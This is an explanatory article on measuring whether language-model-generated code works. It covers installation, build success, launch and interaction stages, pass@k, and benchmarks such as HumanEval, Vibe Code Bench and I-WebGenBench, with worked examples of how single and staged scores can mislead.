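# Measuring whether code written by language models works: build success, dependency correctness and runtime behaviour

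## From source text to a working program: the stages and how they are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write programs from a description in ordinary language. The model returns source text, which is one or more files in a programming language. Before anyone can use the program, other software has to fetch the code it relies on, translate it into a form that a computer or browser can run, and start it. Any of these steps can fail, and a program that gets through all of them may still do the wrong thing. Researchers who evaluate models on programming therefore have to decide which failures to count, and whether to count them together or separately.

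The *build* turns source files into something a user can launch by installing packages, compiling and bundling. The *build success rate* is the share of generated programs that build without error. *Runtime behaviour* is what the program does after launch, including how it responds to a series of user actions.

### Five stages and one booking page

Suppose a model has written a small web page for booking a hotel room. A visitor picks a date and a number of nights, presses a button, sees a confirmation, and can then move to a second page that lists their bookings. The code is in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which programmers can state what type of value each variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text. It uses React, a popular library for building web pages out of reusable parts called components. There are four versions of this page, each with a single fault.

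The first stage is installation. A *dependency* is code that a program needs but does not contain, usually a package from a public registry. The *manifest* is the file that lists the packages a program needs, such as package.json for JavaScript, requirements.txt for Python or pom.xml for many Java projects. An installer reads the manifest, chooses compatible versions of the packages and downloads them. It also downloads *transitive dependencies*, which the program needs only because another package needs them. Installation fails if, for example, the manifest names a package that does not exist, or two packages require incompatible versions of a third.

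The first faulty booking page uses a package for handling dates that its manifest does not list. Installation still succeeds, because every listed package is available. The error appears one stage later, when the build tool cannot find the date package. The error may never appear on a developer's own computer, because an earlier project may have left the package there. Evaluators avoid this by using a *clean environment*, a fresh machine or container that holds only the language's basic tools. The testing framework in *CodegenBench* (2026), a benchmark of how efficient generated code is on different kinds of processor, sets up such an environment before every test.

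The next stage is compiling or bundling. A compiler translates source text into another form, such as machine code. A bundler combines a web page's files and packages into a few files that a browser can load. When this stage fails, the tool normally stops with an error, but the causes vary. *CodegenBench* lists syntax errors, calls to functions the model invented, and missing dependencies, all of which produce the same failed build.

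The second faulty page has a type error because it passes the number of nights as text, "2", to a function that expects a number. Whether this breaks the build depends on the tools. Vite, a common build tool for web pages, converts TypeScript to JavaScript without checking types, and its *Features* documentation page recommends running the TypeScript compiler separately to check them. In Next.js, a framework for React sites, a type error makes the production build fail by default, but a developer can switch the check off with one line, according to the Next.js *typescript* settings page. So the same source file can count as a build failure in one study and a build success in another.

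Neither verdict is clearly better. If the function multiplies the nights by a price of 80, JavaScript converts the text "2" to a number and returns the correct total, 160. If the function adds the nights to an arrival date of the 14th, JavaScript joins the two as text and returns a departure date of 142 instead of 16. A type check rejects both programs, including the one that works, and a build without a type check accepts both.

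The third stage is launch. The third faulty page shows the name on the visitor's most recent booking, and crashes when it first appears because a new visitor has no bookings. TypeScript's ordinary settings do not catch this mistake, so the build succeeds with or without a type check. The visitor sees a blank page because, since version 16, React has removed the entire tree of components from the screen when no component catches an error (React, 2017). An evaluator still has to decide what "launches" means, because the web server delivers the file and a check that only waits for the server to answer would pass this page.

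At the fourth stage the program has to respond to one action, and at the fifth to a sequence of actions. The last faulty page passes the fourth stage because a confirmation appears when the visitor presses the button. It fails the fifth because the booking is missing when they then open the list of bookings.

The fault here is in the program's *state*, the information it holds at a given moment, such as the contents of a shopping cart. React ties each piece of state to a component's place on the screen. React's *Preserving and Resetting State* explains that the library destroys a component's state when the component leaves the screen, so a component that returns later starts from scratch. The model put the booking in the component for the first page, so the booking was lost when the visitor changed page. A test that stops after the first click cannot detect this fault. The usual remedy is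 to hold the booking in a parent component that stays on the screen. Saving it in the browser's storage also works, and keeps it even if the visitor closes the page.

| Faulty version | Install | Compile or bundle | Launch | One booking | Change of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared package | passes | fails | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| Type error, Next.js defaults | passes | fails | not reached | not reached | not reached |
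| Type error, Vite alone | passes | passes | passes | depends on how the code uses the value | depends |
| Crash on first display | passes | passes | fails | not reached | not reached |
| Disappearing booking | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |

### How the language changes what a stage can catch

The table would look different for Python, because Python programs usually run without a separate compile step. Python doesn't check for the undeclared date package until the program reaches the line that imports it. If that line is inside a function, the check happens only when the function is called. A type error likewise appears only when the faulty line runs.

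In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to write complete Python projects modelled on 38 real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of Celery, a tool for running background jobs, imports a file that the model never created. No compiler checked the import, so the error surfaced only when the testing tool tried to load the program, before any test ran. The missing file is an *internal dependency*, another file of the same program, so no installer could have supplied it.

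This makes comparisons between languages unreliable. In *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code*, Kharma, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave five models from 2024 the same 200 tasks in each of four languages. They compiled the Java, C++ and C programs but only checked the syntax of the Python ones. Four of the models scored 100% in Python and the fifth scored 99.5%, while scores in C++ ranged from 77% to 89%. Kharma and colleagues attribute Python's lead to its simpler syntax and dynamic nature. That may explain part of the gap, but the most common compile errors they found were missing imports and wrong package references. A syntax check doesn't detect missing imports, so at least some of the gap must come from the difference in checking rather than from the models.

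Python's advantage may still be real. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) tested whole projects written by three coding agents (models that can also run commands and edit files). Between 80% and 100% of the Python projects ran, depending on the agent, compared with 61.9% of the JavaScript projects overall (65 of 105). The paper's explanation is that Python's requirements.txt is a simple flat list, whereas Java projects combine a complicated pom.xml with deep layers of transitive dependencies. The agents differed at least as much as the languages, though. All of Gemini's Python projects ran but only 28% of its Java projects did, while Claude's success rate was 80% in Java and 60% in JavaScript.

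### Deciding what counts as correct

Installing and compiling are easy to score because the tool signals success or error when it finishes. Later stages need an *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether the observed behaviour is correct. The oracle may be a test, a rule, a person or a judging model. For web pages, it often works through a browser, clicking and typing as a visitor would.

An oracle needs a specification because the same behaviour can be right in one program and wrong in another. The booking should survive a change of page. In React's own example of a chat program, however, preserving state is a bug, because a user who switches from Alice to Bob could accidentally send Bob a half-written message meant for Alice.

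In *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities test coding agents on apps for the OpenHarmony operating system. Each of the 153 tasks starts from a working project to which the agent must add a feature or make a repair. To check that the oracle detects the required change, the curators kept a test only if it failed on the original project and passed on a reference solution. An agent that changes nothing therefore completes no tasks. Some tasks require several behaviours in one app. In a chat screen, for instance, typing must reveal a Send button, pressing it must add the message to the conversation, and clearing the text must hide the button again. The task counts as complete only if the project builds and every test passes.

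Oracles can also fail programs for reasons that have little to do with behaviour. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 recreate a program for hiding messages in images, the result passed about 17% of the tests. Once they told the model which module and package names the tests would look for, the figure rose to 67%. They inspected the failures and found that most of the difference came from tests that looked for entry points under names the program didn't use. This is a single project, but the same problem could occur in others.

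### Stages as gates

A program whose packages do not install cannot build, and one that does not build cannot behave correctly. The stages therefore act as gates, and the chance that a generated program works is a product:

P(works) = P(installs) × P(builds, given installed) × P(behaves, given built)

"Builds" means compiling and bundling once the packages are in place, so the build success rate is the product of the first two factors. "Behaves" covers the launch and everything after it. The equation applies the definition of conditional probability twice, so it holds even if the stages are not independent, as long as each later factor is measured only on programs that passed the previous stage.

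Suppose that two models each write 200 programs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Packages install | 180 of 200 (90%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Builds, given installed | 144 of 180 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Behaves, given built | 72 of 144 (50%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Works | 72 of 200 (36%) | 72 of 200 (36%) |

Models A and B have the same end-to-end score, 0.36, which is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 for A and 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.80 for B. A has a much higher build success rate, at 72% against 45%, but B's programs behave correctly far more often once built, at 80% against 50%. This last measure is a *conditional score*, an average over only the programs that passed an earlier stage. A reader who mistook it for an overall score would conclude that B is much better than A.

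The difference matters for improving either model. If every installation and build fault were fixed, and the repaired programs behaved as well as those that already build, A would rise to 50% and B to 80%. The second assumption is optimistic, because programs that fail to build may well be the ones for harder tasks. In that case, the success rate among programs that already build overstates the model's ability, and the repaired programs would do worse.

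*OpenHarmony Bench* uses such gates. Each run begins in a clean workspace, and the evaluation records whether the project builds at the first attempt. If it does not, the agent gets up to five rounds of repair, in which it receives the compiler's messages but never the test results. If the final build succeeds, scripts install the app on a simulated phone, launch it and run the interface tests. A project that still does not build scores zero on behaviour.

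The agent completed 58.4% of tasks with GLM-5.2 and 57.3% with Kimi-K3, averaged over three runs whose ranges overlap. At the first attempt, 67.1% of the GLM-5.2 projects built, against 87.6% for Kimi-K3, but after repair the build rates were 98.0% and 98.9%. Dividing completion by the final build rate gives the conditional score, about 60% for GLM-5.2 and 58% for Kimi-K3. (Dividing by the first build rate would be a mistake, since some completed projects failed their first build.) The completion score does not show that GLM-5.2 needed much more repair. GLM-5.2 also used about two and a half times as many tokens, the units of text in which providers measure a model's work, and took roughly three times as long per task, although repair may not account for all of the difference.

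The C++ results of Kharma and colleagues come closer to showing the opposite weaknesses of models A and B. Claude 3.5 produced fewer programs that compiled than GPT-4o did, 81.5% against 89.0%, but scored higher on the tests, 91.2% against 88.0%. Multiplying each model's two percentages would not give the share of its programs that work. The researchers added missing imports by hand so that some programs would compile for testing, so the test score includes programs that did not compile as generated. The score is also an average share of tests passed, so programs that fail some tests still add to it.

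A third way to report results is to sort the failures by stage. Pan and colleagues found that in 17.2% of their failed cases the project could not be built, imported or loaded for testing, and that the other 82.8% failed later, through wrong behaviour, crashes or timeouts. These are shares of the failures, not of all programs, so they cannot be used directly in the equation. Models A and B both fail 128 times out of 200, but 56 of A's failures and 110 of B's come before the program can run.

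### HumanEval and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the best-known early benchmark, which did none of this sorting. The paper also introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems, each requiring one self-contained Python function, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A typical function sums the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The prompt gives the function's name and a short description, and the model writes the rest. The function counts as correct if it passes every test.

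Earlier work had mostly scored generated code by how closely it resembled a reference answer, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. Chen and colleagues showed that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Running the tests was clearly an improvement, but it merged every stage into one result, so a syntax error, a missing import and a wrong sum all counted as the same failure. This did little harm with tasks this small, because a lone function has no manifest and no page to display, and these functions did not need to keep state between calls.

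Models give different answers to the same prompt on different attempts, so the score needs a rule about attempts. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests, averaged over all problems. Trying exactly k times and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated n attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

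pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. Say that a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For pass@5 there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, of which C(7, 5) = 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 0.83. It treats the five attempts as if the same one could come up twice, and on average it comes out too low.

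Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Chen and colleagues point out that the second figure depends on an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the attempt that passes. A user who asks for a booking page generally has no such tests. A version of Codex with additional training on correct functions solved 77.5% of the problems when an oracle chose among 100 attempts, and 44.5% when the chosen attempt was the one the model had assigned the highest average probability.

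Allowing more attempts does not separate the stages either. If models A and B each had a 36% chance of passing per attempt on every task, both would have a pass@5 of 1 − 0.64^5, or about 89%, and the score would still not show their opposite weaknesses. However, the formula is not specific to unit tests, and an evaluator could also take c to be the number of attempts that build.

HumanEval has little left to measure. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave six models one attempt at each of its 164 problems. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 2, and 113 were solved by all six models. On the hard portion of BigCodeBench, where the functions have to use external libraries, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 109 of 148. Sharifloo and colleagues found that many of these failures came from prompts that left out details that the tests required, such as the column names in an output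 file, so a model that guessed a different but reasonable name received the same mark as one whose code did not run.

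## The view that one end-to-end test of behaviour is enough

HumanEval could give each function a single mark because its tasks were so small. Some researchers argue that a single mark is also the right way to judge a whole application. They would launch the finished program, use it as a customer would, and report how much of it works. The main example is a benchmark for web applications from the evaluation company Vals AI, which Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vibe Code Bench*. (*Vibe coding* means building software by describing it to a model.)

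Someone who asks for a booking page has no use for one that compiles but cannot take bookings. In a conference summary, Tran and colleagues say their benchmark measures "what users actually care about rather than code syntax". On this view, a failed build needs no separate score. A program that never starts fails every test of behaviour, so the end-to-end score already includes the build success rate as one of its factors. Models A and B from the earlier example produced working programs equally often, so a customer has no reason to prefer either. A separate build score would give A credit for programs that nobody can use. It could also reward models for writing less, since an almost empty page has few packages to install and little to compile.

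Testing behaviour also avoids some arbitrary verdicts. Some build tools accept the booking page that passes the number of nights as text and others reject it, but a tester who books two nights can see whether the price and departure date are right.

Tests that look inside a program also depend on its internal structure and names. *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* (Krishnan, 2025) reports that the Vals AI team first wanted to use unit tests, but could not write them without knowing how each model would organise its code or name its parts. Specifying those details would have made the requests unlike anything a real user writes. Pan and colleagues met the same problem with the program for hiding messages in images. The Vals AI team chose to test only through the browser, where the names inside the code don't matter.

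Finally, parts that work separately may not work together. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) divides a typical application into a database, a server interface, a user interface and deployment, and points out that bugs "at the seams" between them directly affect the score. For example, a page and a server could each pass their own tests even though the page sends requests to an address the server does not recognise.

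### How Vibe Code Bench works

Each of the benchmark's 100 specifications briefly describes an application in non-technical language. Tran and colleagues drafted them with the help of models, and product managers and software engineers then corrected them. Of the applications, 24 are for personal use, such as a habit tracker, 45 are ones someone might build to start a business, and 31 are internal company tools. Twenty-eight of the 100 have to send email, take payments, or both. Half of the specifications are public, and the published results come from the other half, the test split.

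One example is Zeeter, a small social network whose members write posts of up to 280 characters, follow each other, and receive notifications. Ten *workflows* test it, each a task that a user might carry out. In one, the tester signs up, writes a post, edits it, deletes it, and checks that it has disappeared from the home feed and the member's profile. This workflow has eight *substeps*, which are the individual actions and checks. The benchmark has 964 workflows and 10,131 substeps in total.

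The model works alone for up to five hours in an isolated environment with a terminal and a browser. It can use ready-made services for the database, log-in, email and payments. The instructions require React and Vite, include sample deployment files, and tell the model to build and test the application before submitting it.

The evaluation then has four steps:

1. Docker Compose, a tool that builds and starts the containers an application runs in, launches the submission. No container images remain from development, so the packages have to install and the code has to build again. The booking page with the undeclared date package would fail here. If the application does not become reachable, all of its workflows fail.
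2. A browser agent carries out each workflow in a fresh browser session, with new accounts, so that data from one workflow does not affect another. In the paper the agent is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with human reviewers on about 86% of substeps.
3. The agent marks each substep as passed or failed. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps do.
4. The application's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and the model's score is the average over the 50 applications in the test split.

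Tran and colleagues score whole workflows so that successes in one place cannot hide a failure in another. For example, all ten Zeeter workflows include a sign-up, so if the score pooled all the substeps, an application that could only sign people up would earn points from every workflow.

The 90% threshold comes from the rate at which human testers agreed with each other, according to Krishnan. At that threshold, a workflow with six substeps has to pass them all, because five out of six is only 83%, but a workflow with eleven can fail one and still pass. Two of Zeeter's workflows have eleven substeps and check for notifications only in the last substep. An application whose notifications page always stayed empty could therefore pass both workflows and still score 100%.

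Vals AI removed this tolerance on 23 November 2026, and a workflow now passes only if every substep succeeds. The same Zeeter application would score 80%.

### Results in March and December 2026

Tran and colleagues tested 16 models. GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%, and Grok 4.1 Fast came last with 1.2%. The standard errors for the top two are between 4 and 5 points, so their order is uncertain, but both clearly scored higher than Grok 4.1 Fast.

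The paper compares this spread with results on SWE-bench, where models fix reported problems in existing projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench and 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench. This is good evidence for testing whole applications, since building one evidently requires abilities that fixing a bug in a running project doesn't. It is weaker evidence for reporting only one number, because the models' scores would be just as far apart if the evaluators also published a launch rate.

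Evaluators can still use a single score to locate weaknesses if they break it down by type of task. Models averaged 34.2% on the 37 test applications that needed neither email nor payments, and 13.5% on the seven that needed both. Seven applications is a small sample, and they may also be harder in other ways.

Models have improved since then. In October, with the 90% threshold still in place, Vals AI measured 91.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 running as a single agent at medium effort, about 30 points above the best result in the paper.

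The November update changed more than the threshold. A second model now reviews each failed check and discards it if the recorded evidence does not support it, and Vals AI also fixed or removed ambiguous test steps. It then regraded the existing applications without asking the models to rebuild them. Scores fell across the board, even though the second review can only remove failures. On 3 December, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* leaderboard listed 53 models:

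| Model | Score, 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (7th) | 78.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (last) | 3.0% |

These figures are not comparable with the 61.8% in the paper. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 13 points lower than in October, but the two results come from different runs, so the stricter grading may account for only part of the drop.

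The update also weakened the objection that this kind of testing is expensive. In 2025 Krishnan put the cost of evaluating an application at 10 to 20 dollars, often more than it cost to generate. Vals AI now puts it at about 2 dollars.

### How much of the program has to work

If the user's experience is what matters, an average over features may be too generous, because a shop whose checkout fails is of little use even if its other pages work. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only applications that are fully correct at the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 managed this 46% of the time and GPT-5.2 42%, and no open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) exceeded 12%. The paper also reports a rate of complete failure, which reached 40% among the open-weight models, evidently because Zhong and colleagues thought it useful to distinguish an application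 with one fault from one that does nothing.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) applies the strict rule to larger products, so a build passes only if it passes every one of its test plans. Replit, a platform where people build software by sending requests to an agent, uses this benchmark to choose its models. The benchmark's 17 products are built through a total of 241 feature requests, and a browser agent tests each product only when it is finished. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

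Most of that gap arises because a product has no failures only if it passes every one of its test plans, and there are 544 plans, or 32 per product on average. If a model had a 98% chance of passing each plan, and failures were independent, a product would have no failures with a probability of 0.98^32, or about 52%. The best models did somewhat better, perhaps because their failures were concentrated in a few builds. The 65% is the relevant figure for a customer who needs the whole product, while the 98% may be more informative for a developer who is willing to fix a few features.

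In *NL2Repo-Pro*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask agents to build software libraries modelled on real ones, with a median of 74,000 lines of code. They argue that a single verdict on the whole task misses how much of the library works, while the share of tests passed can overstate it. This overstatement could happen if, for example, half of the tests covered one easy feature. They propose specifying and measuring the library feature by feature instead. That is still a test of behaviour, so their objection concerns the unit of scoring and leaves open whether the build needs its own score.

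### What a score of zero can mean

Suppose that three models each build Zeeter, and all three applications score zero.

| Application | Fault | Launches | Workflows passed | After a one-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A package is missing from the manifest | no | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Second | The page was built without the database's address | yes | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Third | Sign-up works, but leads to an empty page | yes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

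The applications are invented, but Vals AI found that models often produced the second fault. They supplied the database's address through a setting that takes effect only when the container runs, whereas the page needs the address during the build. The build finishes and the page appears, but nobody can sign up, so every workflow fails.

The score does not distinguish the first two applications, which are almost finished, from the third, which has hardly begun. Publishing a launch rate would set the first application apart, but would still group the second with the third.

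Zeros are common enough for this to matter. Among the five lowest-scoring models in the paper, 73.2% of applications scored zero, and 14.0% never started. With 50 applications per model, that is 183 zeros out of 250. Of these, 35 applications never started and 148 started but failed every workflow. The five best models had 32 zeros, all from applications that started. Tran and colleagues conclude that models improve mainly by producing fewer zeros rather than by making small gains on every application.

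These figures can also be used to estimate how much a separate launch score would have explained. The five weakest models averaged 9.3% overall, and 10.9% on the 86% of their applications that started. If the other 14% had also launched and done as well, the overall average would have risen by only about 1.5 points, still far below the 55.6% average of the five best models. Failure to launch therefore explains very little of the difference between the two groups, which is probably the best evidence in the paper for the single-score view.

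However, the models had a lot of help with deployment. Krishnan reports that before the team revised its instructions, even leading models sometimes chose tools they could not set up correctly, or submitted an application without checking that it would build. The final instructions prescribe the tools and give examples of the deployment files, and some packages are preinstalled in the development environment. Launch failures may well be more common when a model has to make these choices itself. Tran and colleagues also acknowledge that results from a single set of web technologies may not carry over to others.

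### Reading the causes from the logs

A defender of the single score can reply that it was never supposed to diagnose anything. Evaluators who want to know why an application failed can read the build messages, the record of the model's actions and the browser agent's notes. Tran and colleagues do some of this. They sorted the failed workflows of applications that had started into six categories:

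| Cause | Share of failed workflows |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 46.7% |
| Sign-up, log-in or user roles | 20.4% |
| Application blocks an action it should allow | 14.8% |
| Display or navigation | 6.0% |
| Wrong data or server logic | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The table counts failed workflows, not faults. In Zeeter, a broken sign-up form causes ten failures, while a broken search box causes one. The 20.4% for sign-up and log-in may therefore come from a small number of mistakes. The categories also do not always show the stage at which the model went wrong. The missing database address would look like a sign-up problem to anyone testing through the browser, although the mistake is in the build settings.

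The paper gives much less detail about the applications that never started. It gives the launch failure rate for the weakest five models as a group and does not divide those failures into installation, compilation and start-up. The Vals AI leaderboard page describes some of the problems, based on a manual reading of the logs. Most models got their installation commands wrong at the first attempt, and the weakest wasted much of their time on them. Others kept changing files until the time ran out, or submitted unfinished work with plenty of time left. The page does not give the frequency of each problem, but Tran and colleagues have published the study's action records and generated applications, so other researchers could work it out.

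Such reading has already changed the benchmark. Krishnan describes models that were still adding features when they reached the five-hour limit. They had not prepared the application for deployment, so it scored zero however much of it worked. The test's design partly caused those zeros, which would not have been clear from the scores alone. The team now warns the model when 30 minutes remain. Krishnan also warns against turning data into metrics too early, and recommends studying individual applications.

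But reading logs by hand is slow, and 53 models with 50 applications each make 2,650 records. Launch failures are much easier to count because the evaluation already checks whether each application deploys before the browser agent begins. Vals AI could publish a launch rate for every model with almost no extra work.

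## The view that build success and interaction should be reported separately

A launch rate would not distinguish Zeeter's second version from its third, because both start and then fail every workflow. Some researchers therefore want evaluators to report separately how often a model's programs build and how often the controls on the resulting pages respond to a user. They are concerned about pages that compile and look finished but have buttons and sliders that do nothing.

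Early in 2026, *PaperVoyager* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described an agent that turns a research paper into an interactive web page, and tested it on 19 topics. In June the same team released I-WebGenBench, a benchmark that sets a similar task for general-purpose models and reports build success and interaction separately. In one example, Kimi-K2.5 produced a polished page with a slider, a scatter plot and toggle switches, none of which responded. A page by GPT-5.4 looked sparse, but its controls worked.

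The same model can fail at both building and interaction. In *UI2App* (2026), GPT-5.4 made a convincing-looking text editor in which typing produced no text. Another of its builds failed because the code imported an icon under a name that the installed version of the package did not use. Changing one word could fix the import, but the editor needs someone to write its missing logic.

### How the pages are made

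I-WebGenBench has 201 specifications, drawn from scientific papers in five fields that include biology, economics, computer science and human–computer interaction. From each paper, a model designs a page that lets visitors explore the paper's ideas, and human experts curate the result. The instructions specify three to ten interactive features, such as adjustable parameters, and five parts: an opening summary, a diagram of the method, a simulation, charts of the results and a conclusion.

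The model under test receives a specification of about 40 lines and returns a single file of React and TypeScript. The evaluators have to supply the rest of the project, including the manifest. This build success rate can therefore detect fewer kinds of failure than the build of the booking page could. A syntax error or an import of a missing package would stop the build, but a model cannot fail by listing incompatible package versions, because it does not list any.

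A file that breaks off halfway does not compile, so the team gave each model its maximum output length, which ranged from 8,192 tokens for WebGenAgent-SFT-8B to 384,000 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The team blames short limits for many of the failed builds, but they can only be part of the explanation. Qwen-3.5's code nearly always built with a limit of 16,384 tokens, while DeepSeek-V3.2's code did not build reliably with 64,000.

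### The probe

Once a page builds, an automatic probe tries its controls using Playwright, a tool that operates a browser from a script. For example, a page about an optimisation method might have a slider for the step size, a menu of example functions and a Run button.

1. The probe goes through the displayed page, lists the interactive elements and records where each one is. Here it finds three.
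2. It picks an action to suit each type of element. It sets the slider to its midpoint, chooses an option from the menu and presses the button. If there were a text box, it would type into it.
3. Playwright performs the actions, and after each one the probe checks for changes in the *DOM* (document object model), the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. A browser feature called MutationObserver records any element that appears or disappears and any attribute that changes.

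An action gets a response if it causes at least one recorded change. The probe works without a description of what each control is for or a judging model, so running it on thousands of pages takes little labour or compute.

I-WebGenBench's published definitions make both figures shares of all N generated programs:

Build Success Rate = (1/N) × Σ built(p)

Interaction Rate = (1/N) × Σ responds(p)

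Here built(p) is 1 if program p builds and 0 otherwise, and responds(p) is 1 if at least one action on p changes the DOM.

A vision model also scores the page using screenshots taken before and after each action. It gives up to 40 points for interaction, based on whether the responses make scientific sense, 30 for appearance, and a combined 25 for following the specification and clarity. An automatic stability check gives up to 5 more. These scores have the usual uncertainties of using a model as a judge, but they are a useful comparison for the probe.

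### A gap that build rates hide

Depending on the field, GPT-5.4 built 98% to 100% of its pages and had an interaction rate of 48% to 66%. Qwen-3.5 built 93% to 100%, but its interaction rate was only 12% to 19%. The two models look almost equal on build rate alone. An end-to-end score would presumably show that Qwen-3.5 was much weaker, but not that its builds were already close to perfect. A separate build rate is useful to anyone trying to improve Qwen-3.5, because it shows that more training on writing code that compiles would gain almost nothing.

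The vision model's marks show a similar weakness:

| Model | Appearance (of 30) | Interaction (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.5 (82%) | 27.8 (70%) |
| PaperVoyager | 19.9 (66%) | 22.5 (56%) |
| Qwen-3.5 | 21.2 (71%) | 16.3 (41%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6 (52%) | 20.3 (51%) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 14.6 (49%) | 13.9 (35%) |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 5.5 (18%) | 4.5 (11%) |

Qwen-3.5's pages looked better than those of PaperVoyager, the team's own agent, but worked less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned about the same share of the marks for looks as for function, so the gap between the two varies a lot from model to model.

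In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 coding agents the designs for 18 web and mobile applications. Human annotators had marked 8,487 controls in the designs and recorded what most of them should do. The evaluation scores separately whether a control is in the right place and whether it works. On the web applications, the agents averaged 0.642 for placement and 0.543 for behaviour, and 13 of the 14 scored lower on behaviour. GPT-6 Astra had the best placement score, 0.756, but scored 0.505 on behaviour, well below Grok 4.6 at 0.664.

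*VISTA* supports I-WebGenBench's particular pair of figures less than it supports the general claim that a page can look finished and not work, because placing a control correctly is different from building successfully. In an audit of 12 of the agents, Guo and colleagues found at least one unresponsive control in 90.1% of the web applications. But a web application in *VISTA* has about 325 marked controls on average. If the probe tried them all, each had a 99% chance of responding, and failures were independent, 96% of applications would contain at least one unresponsive control. The behaviour average of 0.543 is therefore a better guide than the 90.1% figure to how much of an application works.

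### State variables and sidebars

The I-WebGenBench team also looked for features of the code that were associated with better pages. They first counted the state variables in 1,410 pages. Each state variable stores one piece of information about the page's current state, such as a slider's position.

| State variables | Average score | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 8.9 | 33 |
| 3 to 8 | 35.2 | 551 |
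| 9 to 17 | 34.4 | 795 |
| 18 to 20 | 31.5 | 24 |
| 21 or more | 25.9 | 7 |

The team concludes that moderate complexity works best. The low score in the first row makes sense, since a page that stores almost no state has little to update when a visitor moves a slider. The decline among pages with the most state variables is based on 31 pages. About 95% of the pages have between 3 and 17 state variables, and within that range the averages differ by less than a point.

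The pages also come from models whose overall scores range from 13.0 to 79.4. If the weak models wrote most of the very simple pages, the table partly compares models rather than amounts of state. Comparing pages written by the same model would be a fairer test.

The second finding is that the 63 pages with a sidebar had an interaction rate of 51.1%, against 38.1% for the rest, and scored 3 points higher overall. The team cannot rule out selection effects, but suggests that the sidebar itself helps models write better pages.

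The probe's design may account for some of this difference. A sidebar usually holds buttons that switch between views, and 59% of the sidebar pages had explicit code for switching views, compared with 24% of the others. Switching views replaces part of the page, so a working navigation button almost always changes the DOM. If a page had six working navigation buttons and six sliders that did nothing, half of its controls would respond, but visitors could not explore any of the science. The extra 3 points on the overall score are harder to explain this way, but that difference is small.

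### Three possible meanings of the Interaction Rate

In biology, Qwen-3-Max has a build success rate of 48.8% and an interaction rate of 54.5%. This is impossible under the published definitions. A page that does not build has no controls that can respond, so the interaction rate cannot exceed the build success rate.

The reported rate is probably a share of controls rather than pages. The team's chart of the probe results shows the number of responsive controls beside the total for each model, with the interaction rate above the bars. Dai and colleagues had already used a similar measure in *PaperVoyager*, where they reported the proportion of tested controls that failed. The sidebar result also fits, since 51.1% of 63 pages is 32.2 pages. A count of whole pages could not produce 51.1% unless the team left out some of the 63.

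Qwen-3.5's results also make more sense on this reading. Under the published definition, an interaction rate of 12% to 19% would mean that no control changed anything on more than 80% of its pages. It would then be odd for the vision model to give those pages 16.3 out of 40 for interaction.

Even the share of controls that respond can mean two things. Suppose a model writes three programs. The first has 2 controls and both respond, the second has 18 and 9 respond, and the third does not build.

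| Quantity | Built programs only | Failed build counts as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with at least one responsive control | 100% | 67% |
| Share of controls that respond, averaged over programs | 75% | 50% |
| Share of controls that respond, all controls pooled | 55% | 55% |

The published definition corresponds to the 67%. It is lenient because one working button is enough for a page to count. The last row is the same in both columns because a program that never builds adds no controls to the pool. An evaluator who pools the controls therefore leaves out the failed builds, perhaps unintentionally.

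### What a change in the DOM can and cannot show

The DOM can change after an action even when the page has handled the action incorrectly. *WebRISE* (2026) describes a generated shopping cart in which the tester unticks the only selected item. The tick disappears, but the total still includes the item's price and the checkout button stays available. I-WebGenBench's probe would record a response. The *WebRISE* evaluation derives the expected result of each action from the task's requirements. It fails this page because the total should have returned to zero.

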